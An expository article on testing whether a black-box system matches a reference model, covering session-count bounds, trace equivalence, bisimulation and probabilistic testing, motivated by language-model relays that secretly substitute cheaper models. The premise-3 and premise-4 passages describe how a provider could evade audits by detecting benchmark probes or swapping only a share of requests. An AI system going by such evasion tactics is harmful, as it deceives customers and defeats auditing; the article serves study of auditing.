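# Testing whether a black-box system matches a reference model through interactive queries

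## The question and the argument for testing by interaction

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose internals are hidden. To test one against a reference model, a tester sends it inputs, records the outputs, and decides from the record whether it behaves like the model. Software engineers do this when they check a product against its specification. Cryptographers ask a similar question when they try to distinguish a cipher from true randomness, as do statisticians when they test whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The tester can always send only a limited number of inputs, and wants to know how far to trust the verdict.

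A relay is a reseller that passes customers' messages on to language models run by other companies. A customer who pays for a named model gets back text that doesn't prove which model wrote it, and the relay keeps more of the fee if it used a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers. They checked 24 of the models on offer, and 11 failed an identity test. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test this kind of service in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*

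In this example the relay is the black box, and the named model, as its developer serves it, is the reference model. Each message the customer sends is a probe. A session is one run from a fresh start, with one or more turns of probe and response, and the transcript is the sequence of probes and responses so far. The questioning is interactive because the customer can read the transcript before choosing the next probe. Opening a new conversation is a reset, which is meant to return the black box to its starting state so that another session can begin. Copying, a stronger power that relay customers usually lack, means running several tests from the same internal state in the middle of a session.

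How much the customer can do also depends on what they know about the reference model, and there are three cases.

A full description gives the tester every state of the reference model and every step the model can take. Engineers have such descriptions for small controllers and network protocols. With one, the tester can work out in advance which probes would expose a given fault.

When the reference model's probabilities can be computed, the tester can calculate how likely it was to produce any given transcript. Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights can do this. The weights describe the model completely, but nobody can survey everything a model of that size might do, so in practice testers use them to score transcripts. In *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method for open-weight models, the auditor collects replies from the service and computes how surprising each one is under the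 claimed model.

With only sample access, the tester can query the reference model but cannot inspect its internals, just as with the system being tested. Miao and colleagues assume this case because the developers of many commercial models do not release the weights. Their auditor sends the same probes to the relay being tested and to a trusted official service, then compares the two sets of answers.

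### Two kinds of error and a basic count

A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same probe can draw different replies from the same model. One odd reply is therefore weak evidence of a difference, and any decision rule will sometimes be wrong. Declaring a difference when the two systems match is a false alarm, or type-I error, and its probability is the false-alarm rate, α. Missing a real difference is a type-II error. Power is the probability of declaring a difference when there is one of a stated size.

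Neither a test's false-alarm rate nor its power means much without the other, because a test that never flags anybody has a perfect false-alarm rate. In *API-TAIL*'s experiments, two older audit tests, recalibrated to tolerate the settings that honest providers use, flagged honest services at most 0.5% of the time. They also had zero power against a provider that swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests.

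To work out how many sessions keep both errors small, suppose the customer has settled on one test, meaning a plan for the session and a rule that marks the finished transcript as a success or a failure. The test succeeds with probability p on the reference model and p + A on a substitute. (If the substitute succeeds less often, the labels "success" and "failure" can be swapped.) The customer runs N sessions with a reset before each, and declares a difference if the share of successes exceeds p + A/2, halfway between the two rates.

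Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray from its expected value. For N independent sessions, the probability that the share lands at least ε above its expected value is at most exp(−2Nε²), and the same limit holds for landing at least ε below. A false alarm requires the reference to come out A/2 too high. A miss requires the substitute to come out A/2 too low. Putting ε = A/2 into the inequality caps each error at exp(−NA²/2), and this is no larger than a chosen δ once

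N = 2 ln(1/δ)/A².

For a gap of A = 0.1 and an error of δ = 0.01, the formula gives 2 × 4.605/0.01 = 921.03, so the customer needs 922 sessions. Da Silveira and Smid (2020) do the same calculation in *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin* for a coin biased toward heads or tails by a known amount.

| Gap A | Sessions for δ = 0.01 | Sessions for δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 111 |
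| 0.1 | 922 | 2,764 |
| 0.01 | 92,104 | 276,311 |
| 0.001 | 9,210,341 | 27,631,022 |

Reducing the probability of error from 1% to one in a million only triples the number of sessions needed. The size of the gap between the system and the reference model matters more, since detecting a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many sessions.

Some real gaps are very large. Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model answered 83.82% correctly through the official service, but the supposedly identical model answered about 37% correctly through each of three resellers. For a gap of 0.47, the formula gives about 43 sessions, with a new question drawn at random for each.

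The formula gives a number of sessions that is sufficient in general, but fewer can be enough. If the reference model never passes the test, a single success shows that the system is a substitute. A substitute that passes one time in ten has a 99% chance of passing at least once in 44 sessions, whereas the general formula gives 922. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses success rates of 0 and ε as an example in which the required number of sessions grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². When the success rates are close to one half, however, any method needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/A² sessions, as da Silveira and Smid note.

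The test can also require more sessions, because the calculation assumed that the customer knows p, the reference's success rate. A customer who has only samples of the reference must estimate p too. The same inequality, applied to the difference between the two measured shares, then gives 4 ln(1/δ)/A² sessions on each system, or 1,843 each on the relay and the official service in the worked example. The customer must also specify A beforehand to fix N. Avoiding this requires a stopping rule, which determines during the test whether the evidence is already sufficient.

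### The argument in four premises

The count supports a general case for testing by interaction, which rests on four premises:

1. If the black box and the reference model differ, some finite test succeeds with different probabilities on the two.
2. The tester can find that test within the budget.
3. Sessions are independent repeats of one fixed system.
4. The gap between the two probabilities is large enough for the number of sessions the tester can afford.

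If all four premises hold, then when a system differs from the reference, a tester can show this at any confidence level chosen in advance. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so any doubt about the conclusion must be about a premise, and each of the four can fail.

Premise 1 depends on what "differ" means. Two systems can work differently inside and still produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, whatever the tester sends. A customer who only reads transcripts can't tell them apart, and may not care to. Some definitions of sameness are stricter. Bisimulation, for example, pairs the internal states of two systems and requires each state in a pair to match every step the other can take. Two systems can fail this standard even when ordinary sessions with them look identical.

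Premise 2 is a much stronger claim than premise 1, because a revealing test can exist without anyone knowing what it is. Suppose a relay's model behaves oddly only after one particular phrase, and the customer has a list of 1,000 candidate phrases. Testing them all at 922 sessions each takes 922,000 sessions, and a 1% false-alarm rate per phrase would wrongly flag up to ten phrases on average. Longer conversations make the search harder. Even with only five permitted messages per turn, a ten-turn session has 9,765,625 possible sequences of probes.

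Premise 3 is less realistic for companies than for coins. A relay might assign each customer to one model for the day, in which case 922 sessions in one day amount to a single observation of how it assigns customers. It might also change models the following week. Zhang and colleagues caution that passing their checks in one period does not show that a service stayed consistent afterwards. Finally, the relay might recognise the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that detects well-known benchmark questions, sends them to the genuine model and sends all other queries to a cheaper one. An audit built on such questions would test only the genuine model, not the one that ordinary customers use.

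Premise 4 is about money. Given the first three premises and any gap above zero, a finite number of sessions is enough for every δ, so the difference is detectable in principle. But those sessions may cost more than anyone can pay, and a provider can raise the cost deliberately. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that sends only a random share of requests to the substitute. If a full swap would open a gap of 0.1, swapping one session in ten leaves a gap of 0.01, and the number of sessions the customer needs rises from 922 to 92,104. The provider gives up nine tenths of its savings but may still find this worthwhile.

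### Why a match is harder to show than a difference

The argument implies that a tester can expose a difference between the system and the reference model, but not that the tester can confirm a match. The reason is already clear from the basic count.

The limit on false alarms used only p, the success rate of the reference. If the share of successes crosses the threshold, the customer can therefore reject a match at the chosen error rate without knowing what is inside the relay. The limit on misses also assumed that a black box other than the reference would succeed with probability p + A. Without that assumption, a share that does not cross the threshold is only weak evidence of a match. A substitute with a gap of 0.01 on this test would cross the threshold in at most about 5% of 922-session audits. A substitute that behaves like the reference on this test but differs on another would cross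 it no more often than the reference does.

In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) prove a version of this without probabilities. They place one system above another if it can show all of the other's behaviours. Whatever a tester observes in the lower system could therefore also have been observed in the higher one. The tester can conclude from an observation only that the black box is among the systems that could have produced it. They call this the indistinguishability condition. At the top of the order is a "chaos" system, which can show every behaviour, so no observation rules it out. Even a complete record of the black box's behaviours would not help, because the tester could not know that it was complete.

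Tests can therefore refute some requirements and verify others, but without further assumptions they cannot do both for any substantive requirement. A tester can refute a prohibition ("never give this reply") by seeing the forbidden reply once, but cannot verify it. An obligation ("be able to give this reply") works the other way round. Matching a reference that has several possible replies to a probe involves both kinds, because the black box must be able to give each of those replies and no others. Seeing one reply that the reference does not allow proves a mismatch, but failing to see one that it does allow proves nothing, just as a run of losses does not prove that a slot machine can never pay out. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and his reason was the huge number of inputs a program can receive. The limit that Torabi Dashti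 and Basin describe would remain even after infinitely many tests.

Tests can establish more if the tester can make assumptions about the black box. If the tester knows that it always gives the same reply to the same input, one reply shows how it will always respond to that input. A weaker assumption is that repeating an input some known number of times will produce every reply the system can give to it. Everyday software testing relies on the first assumption, mostly without stating it. Tests alone can't establish either one. Determinism is itself a prohibition on ever giving two different replies to the same input, so the tester has to learn of it from the source code or take somebody's word for it.

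Torabi Dashti and Basin leave probabilistic guarantees outside their theory, but the condition extends to them fairly easily. A statistical tester asks which systems would have produced the observed transcripts with reasonable probability. That set shrinks as sessions accumulate, and a substitute with a gap of 0.1 is ruled out after about 922 sessions. The set never shrinks to the reference alone, because it still includes systems with smaller gaps and systems that differ only on probes nobody sent. Auditors' hypotheses reflect this limit. Cai and colleagues define an honest provider as one whose replies follow the right distribution on every prompt a user might send. Miao and colleagues test the narrower claim that the distributions agree on a fixed list of probes. They reach a verdict with five probes and 250 requests to the relay, and a pass means that the test found no detectable difference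 on those five probes.

A verdict of "different" does not identify the cause of the difference. Miao and colleagues point out that their test cannot distinguish a swapped model from a hidden prompt, an added search tool or some other change in how the relay serves the right model. Honest providers also choose their own sampling settings and default instructions, usually without publishing them, and each choice affects the output. *API-TAIL* compares a service with a set of legitimate configurations of the claimed model, because a customer who compares it with only one may detect a real difference and wrongly accuse an honest provider.

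## When two systems count as the same

Premise 1 requires every difference between two systems to show up in some finite test. Whether it does depends on how sameness is defined, and computer scientists have proposed many definitions. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, arranges eleven of them by how many systems each treats as the same, and his later survey, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, covers fifteen. Trace equivalence treats the most systems as the same, and bisimulation the fewest.

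Both definitions start from a labelled transition system, which consists of states, actions and steps. A step s —a→ t means that a system in state s can perform action a and move to state t. Several steps from one state may have the same action, and the transition system need not include a rule for choosing between them. An action can be anything an observer could record, such as a probe together with its response.

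A trace is a sequence of actions that a system can perform from its starting state, including the empty sequence. Two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces. Van Glabbeek pictures the system as a closed box with a display that shows the name of the current action. An observer writes down the names, and two boxes are equivalent if they can produce the same records. For stochastic systems, the definition also requires each input-output sequence to have the same probability in both systems.

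### Two drinks machines

Suppose a drinks machine accepts a coin (action a) and then supplies either tea (b) or coffee (c). After accepting the coin, a flexible machine can supply either drink. A committed machine looks the same from outside, but when it accepts the coin, it enters either a state where it can supply only tea or a state where it can supply only coffee. Process theorists write the flexible machine as a(b + c) and the committed machine as ab + ac.

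The two machines have the same four traces: the empty trace, a, ab and ac. They are therefore trace equivalent, although the difference between them would matter to a customer who wants tea.

Bisimulation captures the difference by comparing states as well as sequences. A relation R that pairs states of one system with states of another is a bisimulation if, whenever it pairs s with t, two conditions hold for every action a:

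- for every step s —a→ s′ there is a step t —a→ t′ such that R pairs s′ with t′;
- for every step t —a→ t′ there is a step s —a→ s′ such that R pairs s′ with t′.

Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their starting states.

No bisimulation relates the two drinks machines. When it receives the coin, the committed machine can move to a state that offers only tea. The flexible machine would have to match that step, but its only step for the coin leads to a state that offers both drinks. A bisimulation would have to pair these two states, and it can't, because only the flexible machine can then supply coffee.

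A formula of Hennessy-Milner logic expresses the same difference. As Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti (2013), in *Revisiting Bisimilarity and its Modal Logic for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes*, set it out, the logic has only "true", "not", "and" and an operator ⟨a⟩. The formula ⟨a⟩φ holds in a state if the system can perform a from there and reach a state where φ holds. The formula

⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩true ∧ ⟨c⟩true)

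means that the machine can accept a coin and then be able to supply either drink. It holds for the flexible machine and not for the committed one. Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner proved that such a formula always exists. Provided that no state has infinitely many steps with the same action, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. Every failure of bisimulation therefore has a finite description. This isn't yet a finite test, because checking the "and" in the formula means trying tea and coffee from the same state, and a customer who has already taken the tea can't go back.

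The two notions coincide when both systems are deterministic, meaning that each state has at most one step for each action. To see why, pair every state of one system with every state of the other that has the same traces. Suppose s and t are paired and s can take the step s —a→ s′. Then a is a trace of s, so it is also a trace of t, and t has a single step t —a→ t′. Because s′ is the only state that s can reach by a, the traces of s′ are exactly the continuations of a from s, and likewise for t′ and t. These continuations agree, so s′ and t′ have the same traces and are also paired. The pairing is therefore a bisimulation. The argument fails for the drinks machines because the committed machine can reach two different states after the coin, and its traces combine what is possible from both.

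### Matching probabilities

A system that chooses its steps at random needs a definition that takes account of the odds. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou supplied one, which Blute, Desharnais and colleagues (1997) restate in *Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes*. Write Pₐ(s, u) for the probability that a system in state s moves to state u when the tester chooses action a. To compare two systems, put all their states in one collection and divide it into classes. The division is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy

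Pₐ(s, C) = Pₐ(t, C)

for every action a and every class C, where Pₐ(s, C) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in C. Two states are bisimilar if some such division puts them in the same class.

The totals matter because two systems can divide the same behaviour among different numbers of states. One drinks machine might reach a tea-only state with probability 0.5, while another reaches two tea-only states, which differ only in their internal bookkeeping, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Neither of these states matches the 0.5 alone, but the class containing both does. Finding the classes requires comparing probabilities summed over those same classes, so in practice one proposes a division of the states and checks whether it meets the condition.

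The probabilities for an action may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system refuses the action. Refusals are the only thing an observer can see in this model. Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, point out that without them all processes would be bisimilar. Blute and colleagues give the example of a point that jumps around a plane at random, sideways under one action and up or down under another. It has infinitely many states, but it never refuses either action, so it is bisimilar to a system with a single state. For systems that also produce visible output, one can label each state with its output and require states in the same class to have the same label.

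Hennessy-Milner logic also has a probabilistic version, which replaces ⟨a⟩φ with ⟨a⟩ₚφ. This formula holds in a state if action a leads with probability at least p to states where φ holds. Larsen and Skou proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas, and also exactly when they agree on the results of all tests of a certain kind. If the committed machine chooses between its two states with a fair coin, the formula ⟨a⟩₁⟨b⟩₁true holds for the flexible machine, where tea is certain to be available after a coin is inserted, but not for the committed one, where the probability is only 0.5.

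### When the probabilities shift slightly

Exact equality is a demanding standard for measured probabilities. Suppose the reference model tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the black box does the same with a coin whose probability of tails is 0.500001. The two are not bisimilar, even though a tester who estimated the reference's probabilities from a few thousand samples would usually be off by more than 0.000001.

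Bisimulation metrics replace the yes-or-no verdict with a distance between 0 and 1. The best known is the probabilistic bisimilarity distance, which Josée Desharnais and colleagues introduced. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, define it for systems that run without probes and show a label in each state. Two states with different labels are at distance 1. For two states with the same label, the distance is

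d(s, t) = min over ω of Σ ω(u, v) d(u, v),

where ω is a coupling, that is, a joint distribution over pairs of next states that gives each system its own correct probabilities. Several functions can satisfy these equations, and the distance is the smallest of them.

A coupling runs the two systems side by side and links their random choices. The distance is the lowest probability, over all step-by-step couplings, that the two systems ever show different labels. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

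In one of Fatmi and colleagues' examples, a fair coin and a coin that lands tails with probability 5/8 are each tossed until they land tails. Under the best coupling, both coins land tails with probability 1/2 and both land heads with probability 3/8. In the remaining 1/8 of cases, only the biased coin lands tails, so the labels differ. If both land heads, the process starts again, so the distance d satisfies d = 1/8 + (3/8)d, which gives d = 1/5. More generally, if the biased coin lands tails with probability 1/2 + ε, the distance is ε/(1/2 + ε). When that probability is 0.500001, the distance is about 0.000002.

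The distance d also limits how well a tester can tell the two systems apart. Under the best coupling, the systems show different labels in only a fraction d of runs, so their probabilities of passing any test that reads only the labels differ by at most d. For the coins with distance 1/5, the gap A in the earlier session count is at most 0.2.

Even the distance can change sharply when a probability changes slightly. For example, one coin always lands heads, another lands tails with probability ε, and each is tossed until it lands tails. At ε = 0 the two are bisimilar. At any ε above zero their distance is 1, because with unlimited tosses the second coin is certain to land tails eventually and the first never will. But a tester limited to ten tosses per session might never notice the difference, since at ε = 0.001 tails would appear in about 1% of sessions.

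Fatmi and colleagues had shown that one condition is enough to prevent such jumps between bisimilar states. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the condition is also necessary. The condition is that the two systems can be run side by side so that, with probability 1, they reach the same state. From then on they behave identically, so small errors have only a limited time to accumulate. The 2026 paper also covers states that are not bisimilar. In its opening example, two pairs of states both start at distance 0.05. As the probabilities shift, one pair's distance grows gradually while the other's jumps to 1.

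A tester can avoid the jump by ending every session after a fixed number of turns, which gives both systems the same final state, "session over". If the next-response distributions differ by at most ε in total variation at each turn, given any shared history, then the two systems can be coupled so that the probability they ever disagree within n turns is at most nε.

### A model whose only state is the transcript

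A conversational model may compute each reply from the visible transcript and the new probe, with fresh randomness each time, and store nothing else. Its state is then the transcript h. When the tester sends probe x, the model gives reply y with probability P(y | h, x), and its new state is h with x and y appended. Cryptographers call a system described by such conditional probabilities a random system. Hidden instructions that never change fit this description because they are a fixed part of the model.

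Such a model matches a reference of the same kind exactly when the two give the same next-response distribution for each probe after each reachable transcript. A transcript is reachable if it could occur with some choice of probes. If all these distributions agree, pairing each transcript with itself gives a bisimulation, and the two systems produce every transcript with the same probability.

If some of the distributions disagree, let h be a shortest reachable transcript at which this happens, and let x and y be a probe and a reply whose probabilities differ there. The two systems agree at every earlier turn, so a tester who sends the probes in h will obtain exactly h with the same probability, r, on both. Consider the test that sends the probes in h, then x, and succeeds if the transcript is exactly h, x, y. The gap between its success probabilities on the two systems is r times the difference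 in the probability of y. Premise 1 therefore holds for systems of this kind, though the gap is tiny if h rarely occurs.

Trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide here for the same reason they do in deterministic systems. The replies are random, but the probe and reply together determine which state the model is in.

This link fails when a system has hidden state. Suppose a relay tosses a fair coin at the start of each session to choose which of two models to use throughout. One model replies "yes" to a certain question 90% of the time and the other 10%, however often the customer repeats it. The first reply is "yes" with probability 0.5. After a "yes", there is a 90% chance that the session is using the model that favours "yes", so the next reply is "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

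An engineer could build a system with no hidden state that computes these averages from the transcript and answers "yes" with probability 0.5 at first, 0.82 after one "yes", and so on. It would produce every transcript with the same probability as the relay, but it would not be bisimilar to the relay. After the first "yes", the relay is in a state where the probability of another "yes" is either 0.9 or 0.1, not 0.82. So when there is hidden state, agreement after every reachable transcript still establishes trace equivalence, but not bisimulation.

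Replacing uncertainty about the internal state with a single state that summarises it is a form of determinisation. *Trace semantics via determinization* (Silva, Jacobs and Sokolova, 2015) develops a general theory of traces from this construction. Only a tester who can copy a session could tell the relay from its determinised version. If the tester copied the session after the first "yes" and asked the question once in each of two copies, both would reply "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73 on the relay and 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67, on the determinised version.

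### Which notion a tester should want

Van Glabbeek thinks the aspects of behaviour that matter depend on the user's interests and on the environment in which the system will run. So he does not think process theory should look for one true notion of sameness.

The case for bisimulation is strongest when the system will become part of a larger one. If a drinks machine is connected to an automatic customer that inserts a coin and accepts only tea, the transaction always completes with the flexible machine but sometimes gets stuck with the committed one. The two machines have the same traces, so replacing a component with a trace-equivalent one can break a working system. Bisimulation protects against this because it takes into account what each state can do next. *Structured Operational Semantics and Bisimulation as a Congruence*, by Groote and Vaandrager, gives a format for the rules that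 define ways of combining programs. If the rules follow this format, replacing a component with a bisimilar one yields a bisimilar whole.

Bisimulation is also convenient for someone with full descriptions of both systems, who can check a proposed pairing one step at a time without listing every possible session. Verification software uses bisimulation to shrink large models by merging bisimilar states.

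The main objection to bisimulation is that it makes distinctions no user could notice. *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* (Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, 2003) describes two simple programs in CCS, a language for describing concurrent systems, that are not bisimilar even though either can replace the other in any CCS program without a visible difference. Groote and Vaandrager's results support this objection. In a slightly restricted version of their format, two programs have the same completed traces (those after which nothing more can happen) in every allowed combination exactly when they are related by 2-nested simulation, which is less strict than bisimulation.

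Bernardo and colleagues raise a similar complaint about a standard bisimulation for systems that mix random steps with choices that have no assigned probabilities. In their example, one game offers the players a fair coin and two coins biased in opposite directions, and the other offers only the biased coins. This bisimulation treats the games as different, even though each player's best and worst chances of winning are the same in both.

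For a tester who sends probes and reads replies, the trace-based side has the better argument, as long as the transcript records refusals. The drinks machines looked alike only because their traces listed just the successful actions. A customer who inserts a coin and presses the tea button will sometimes see the committed machine refuse. If that machine is equally likely to choose either state, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in seven sessions is over 99%. The flexible machine never refuses, so trace equivalence distinguishes the two machines once refusals count as responses.

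Bisimulation also takes into account when a system makes its hidden choices. Imagine two machines that accept a coin, whir, and then dispense tea or coffee with equal probability. One chooses the drink before it starts whirring and the other chooses afterwards. Their bisimilarity distance is 1/2, because during the whirring one machine's drink is already fixed while the other still has an even chance of dispensing either. But every transcript has the same probability on both machines, so a tester cannot tell them apart with any number of sessions from a fresh start.

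A larger program that uses either machine only by sending inputs and reading outputs has the same access as the tester, so it will behave the same way with both. Trace equivalence with matching probabilities is therefore the right standard for a relay customer who can open new sessions but not copy one in progress. A tester can enforce bisimulation only if they can copy a session in progress.

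## How repeated tests expose processes that are not bisimilar

In *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, Larsen and Skou (1989) let their tester copy the system. They proved that such a tester can expose any failure of bisimulation with an arbitrarily small probability of error, as long as the system's probabilities are not too finely graded. The full article, *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing*, followed in 1991.

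The systems in this work, which theorists call processes, are those from the previous section that show an observer only whether they refuse an action. *A Testing Equivalence for Reactive Probabilistic Processes* (Kwiatkowska and Norman, 1998) describes such a process as a box with one button for each action. A pressed button goes down if the process performs the action and stays up if the process refuses.

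### A language for tests

Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, write the test language in one line:

t ::= ω | a·t | ⟨t₁, t₂⟩

The test ω presses no button and always succeeds. The test a·t presses button a and, if the button goes down, runs t in the state the process has reached. The test ⟨t₁, t₂⟩ makes two copies of the current state, runs t₁ on one and t₂ on the other, and succeeds if both succeed. Longer tests combine these. Van Breugel and colleagues, who extended the theory to processes with a continuum of states, describe the tests as traces with branch points. At each branch point, the tester copies the current state.

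The probability that test t succeeds from state s follows directly:

- Pr(s, ω) = 1;
- Pr(s, a·t) = Σ Pₐ(s, u) Pr(u, t), summed over the possible next states u, or 0 if s refuses a;
- Pr(s, ⟨t₁, t₂⟩) = Pr(s, t₁) × Pr(s, t₂).

The last line multiplies because the two copies make their later random choices independently.

Larsen and Skou's own tests record more than success or failure. Each run of a test produces an observation, which lists the buttons that went down and those that stayed up on every copy. The test a·⟨b·ω, c·ω⟩, for example, has five possible observations, because either a stays up, or it goes down and then b and c each go down or stay up. On the drinks machines of the previous section, this test inserts a coin, copies the machine, and asks one copy for tea and the other for coffee. Both requests succeed on the flexible machine, and exactly one succeeds on the committed machine.

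### What makes a property testable

Most observations of a random process are only weak evidence, so Larsen and Skou defined testability with the tools of statistical hypothesis testing. Stoelinga and Vaandrager, in *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Automata*, restate the definition. A property φ of states is testable if, for every significance level α, however small, there are a test T and a set E of its observations such that

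- the probability of an observation in E is at least 1 − α when φ holds in the state under test;
- the probability of an observation in E is at most α when φ does not hold.

The tester runs T and, if the observation is in E, declares that φ holds. T can include thousands of copies, so a single run may contain all the repetition the tester needs. The level α here limits both kinds of error, whereas a false-alarm rate limits only one.

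By the theorem, two states are bisimilar exactly when they have the same testable properties, so if they are not bisimilar, some testable property holds in only one of them. A tester who wants to be wrong at most one time in a million can set α to 0.000001, and the definition guarantees that a suitable test exists.

The theorem depends on what Deng and Feng call the minimal probability assumption. As Stoelinga and Vaandrager state it, every probability in the system must be an integer multiple of a single number ε > 0. A process whose only probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 satisfies this with ε = 1/6, and any finite system with rational probabilities satisfies it for some ε. The assumption fails for a coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2, because 1/√2 and 1 − 1/√2 are not both integer multiples of any one number.

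The assumption is that if two states have different probabilities of reaching a given set of states, those probabilities differ by at least ε.

### From a formula to a test

Bisimilar states have the same testable properties. For any action, two bisimilar states have equal probabilities of moving into each class of bisimilar states. By induction from the end of a test back to its beginning, every observation is equally likely from both states, so no set E can be likely from one and unlikely from the other.

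For the other direction, Larsen and Skou used their result that if two states are not bisimilar, some formula of probabilistic Hennessy-Milner logic holds in one but not the other. It remains to show that every formula of the logic is testable, which can be done by building a test that follows the formula's structure.

The formula "true" needs only the test ω. For "not φ", the tester uses the test for φ and reverses the verdict. For "φ₁ and φ₂", the tester makes two copies, tests one formula on each at level α/2, and accepts if both tests accept.

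The minimal probability assumption is needed for ⟨a⟩ₚφ, which requires the probability q that action a leads to a state where φ holds to be at least p. Since q is a multiple of ε, the tester can round p up to a multiple of ε without changing the meaning of the formula. Then either q is at least p, or it is at most p − ε. The tester makes N copies, presses a on each, and tests φ in the states they reach, at level ε/4. A copy passes with probability at least p − ε/4 if the formula holds, and at most p − 3ε/4 if it doesn't. The gap is at least ε/2, so the earlier repeat-count formula gives

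N = 8 ln(1/α)/ε².

If q could lie anywhere below p, there would be no smallest gap and no N that always worked. For example, a system could contain, for every fraction between 0 and 1, a coin that lands heads with that probability. No two of these coins are bisimilar. But the probability of E under any finite test changes continuously with the coin's bias, so it can't jump from below α to above 1 − α between coins with nearly equal biases. A testable property must therefore hold for all of the coins or for none, and the theorem fails for this system. Tossing two particular coins often enough can still tell them apart, but a testable property needs a test that gives a reliable verdict on every state in the system.

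Tests built this way can be very large. When ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, testing the formula ⟨a⟩ₚ⟨b⟩ᵣtrue, with thresholds p and r, takes 3,685 copies for the outer step. In each state they reach, the inner step needs another 738 copies to estimate the probability of b, for a total of about 2.7 million. Another level of nesting would multiply the number again. A tester who knows both processes can often find a test that needs far fewer copies.

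### A coin tossed early or late

Suppose processes U and V each perform a and then b, and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether c is possible after b. U tosses its coin at b, but V tosses its coin at a. Kwiatkowska and Norman discuss almost the same pair.

A tester who presses a, b and c in order succeeds half the time on both U and V. No other sequence of buttons distinguishes them either, just as none distinguished the drinks machines that chose before or after whirring. But the tester can distinguish them by copying the process after a and pressing b and c on each copy. The two copies of U toss separate coins, so both reach c with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The two copies of V share the result of one toss, so both reach c with probability 1/2.

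| Test | Success on U | Success on V |
|---|---|---|
| Press a, b, c once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Press a, make two copies, press b, c on each | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Press a, b, make two copies, press c on each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Press a, b, c in each of two fresh sessions | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Only the second test has a gap between the two processes' probabilities of passing. Copying after b is too late to tell them apart, because both have already made their random choice. With a gap of 1/4, the repeat-count formula gives 2 × 4.605/0.0625 = 147.4, so 148 repetitions keep both error probabilities below 1%.

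Using the full observations can reduce this number further. The two copies always agree about c on V, but on U they disagree half the time. A single disagreement therefore rules out V, and the chance that U produces none in seven repetitions is 1/128, or about 0.8%. The formula gave 148 because it used only the rate at which both copies succeed.

Deng and Feng's proof of the testing theorem gives the general reason why copies help. After pressing a, the tester doesn't know which state the process is in, and each possible state has its own chance of passing the rest of the test. By running the rest of the test once per session, the tester can measure only the average of these chances. Running it on two copies also gives the average of their squares, three copies give the average of their cubes, and so on. The chance of completing b and c after a is always 1/2 for U, but either 0 or 1 for V.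 Both average 1/2, but the average of the squares is 1/4 for U and 1/2 for V.

To turn this into a proof, Deng and Feng group together states that no test can tell apart. They then construct a test under which some of the groups have success probabilities that are positive and all different. If there are n such groups, running this test on 1, 2, ..., n copies gives n equations for a state's probabilities of moving into these groups, which have only one solution. They repeat the argument for any groups that always fail the test. Two states that agree on every test must therefore have equal probabilities of moving into each group, which makes them bisimilar.

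Their argument covers all processes with finitely many states. It uses neither modal logic nor the minimal probability assumption, so it applies even to the coin with probability 1/√2. It shows that for any two states that are not bisimilar, some test succeeds with a different probability on each. A tester can then tell the states apart by repeating that test, with more repetitions needed when the difference between the two probabilities is smaller.

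### When copying is realistic

Stoelinga and Vaandrager accept that a tester can copy a sequential program if its memory can be saved at any moment. Restoring the saved memory twice gives the tester two copies of the program in the same state. But they object that for many distributed systems, nobody can copy any state except the initial one.

In some programming languages, the surrounding program can do the copying. *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi (Long Version)* (2014) studies a small language that evaluates an argument before passing it to a function. If a program tosses a coin and returns a function that depends on the result, the surrounding program can call that function repeatedly without another toss. In this language, two programs are bisimilar exactly when no surrounding program can distinguish them.

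Kwiatkowska and Norman allow a limited form of copying. They consider bisimulation too strict for pairs like U and V, because tossing the coin before or after a has no effect on how it lands. Their tester may copy a state but must press a different button first on each copy. The copies then show what would have happened in a single run if the user had chosen differently. Since the test that separates U from V requires pressing b on both copies, their rule excludes it, and they treat the two processes as equivalent.

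The limited rule still reveals differences that ordinary sessions miss. Suppose that after a, a process moves with equal probability to one of two states. In the first state, b leads to d and c leads to e; in the second, b leads to f and c leads to g. Another process is the same except that it pairs d with g and f with e. In an ordinary session, the tester can press only b or c after a, so it sees the same probabilities on both processes. If it can press each button on a separate copy of the state reached after a, it sees d and e together half the time on the first process and never on the second.

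### Testing with only a reset

Larsen and Skou's tester uses copies both to repeat an experiment and to explore what else could have happened from the same state. A reset only lets the tester repeat the experiment. Stoelinga and Vaandrager add a reset button to van Glabbeek's closed box with a display. Their tester can't choose the actions, and learns about the process only by running it many times.

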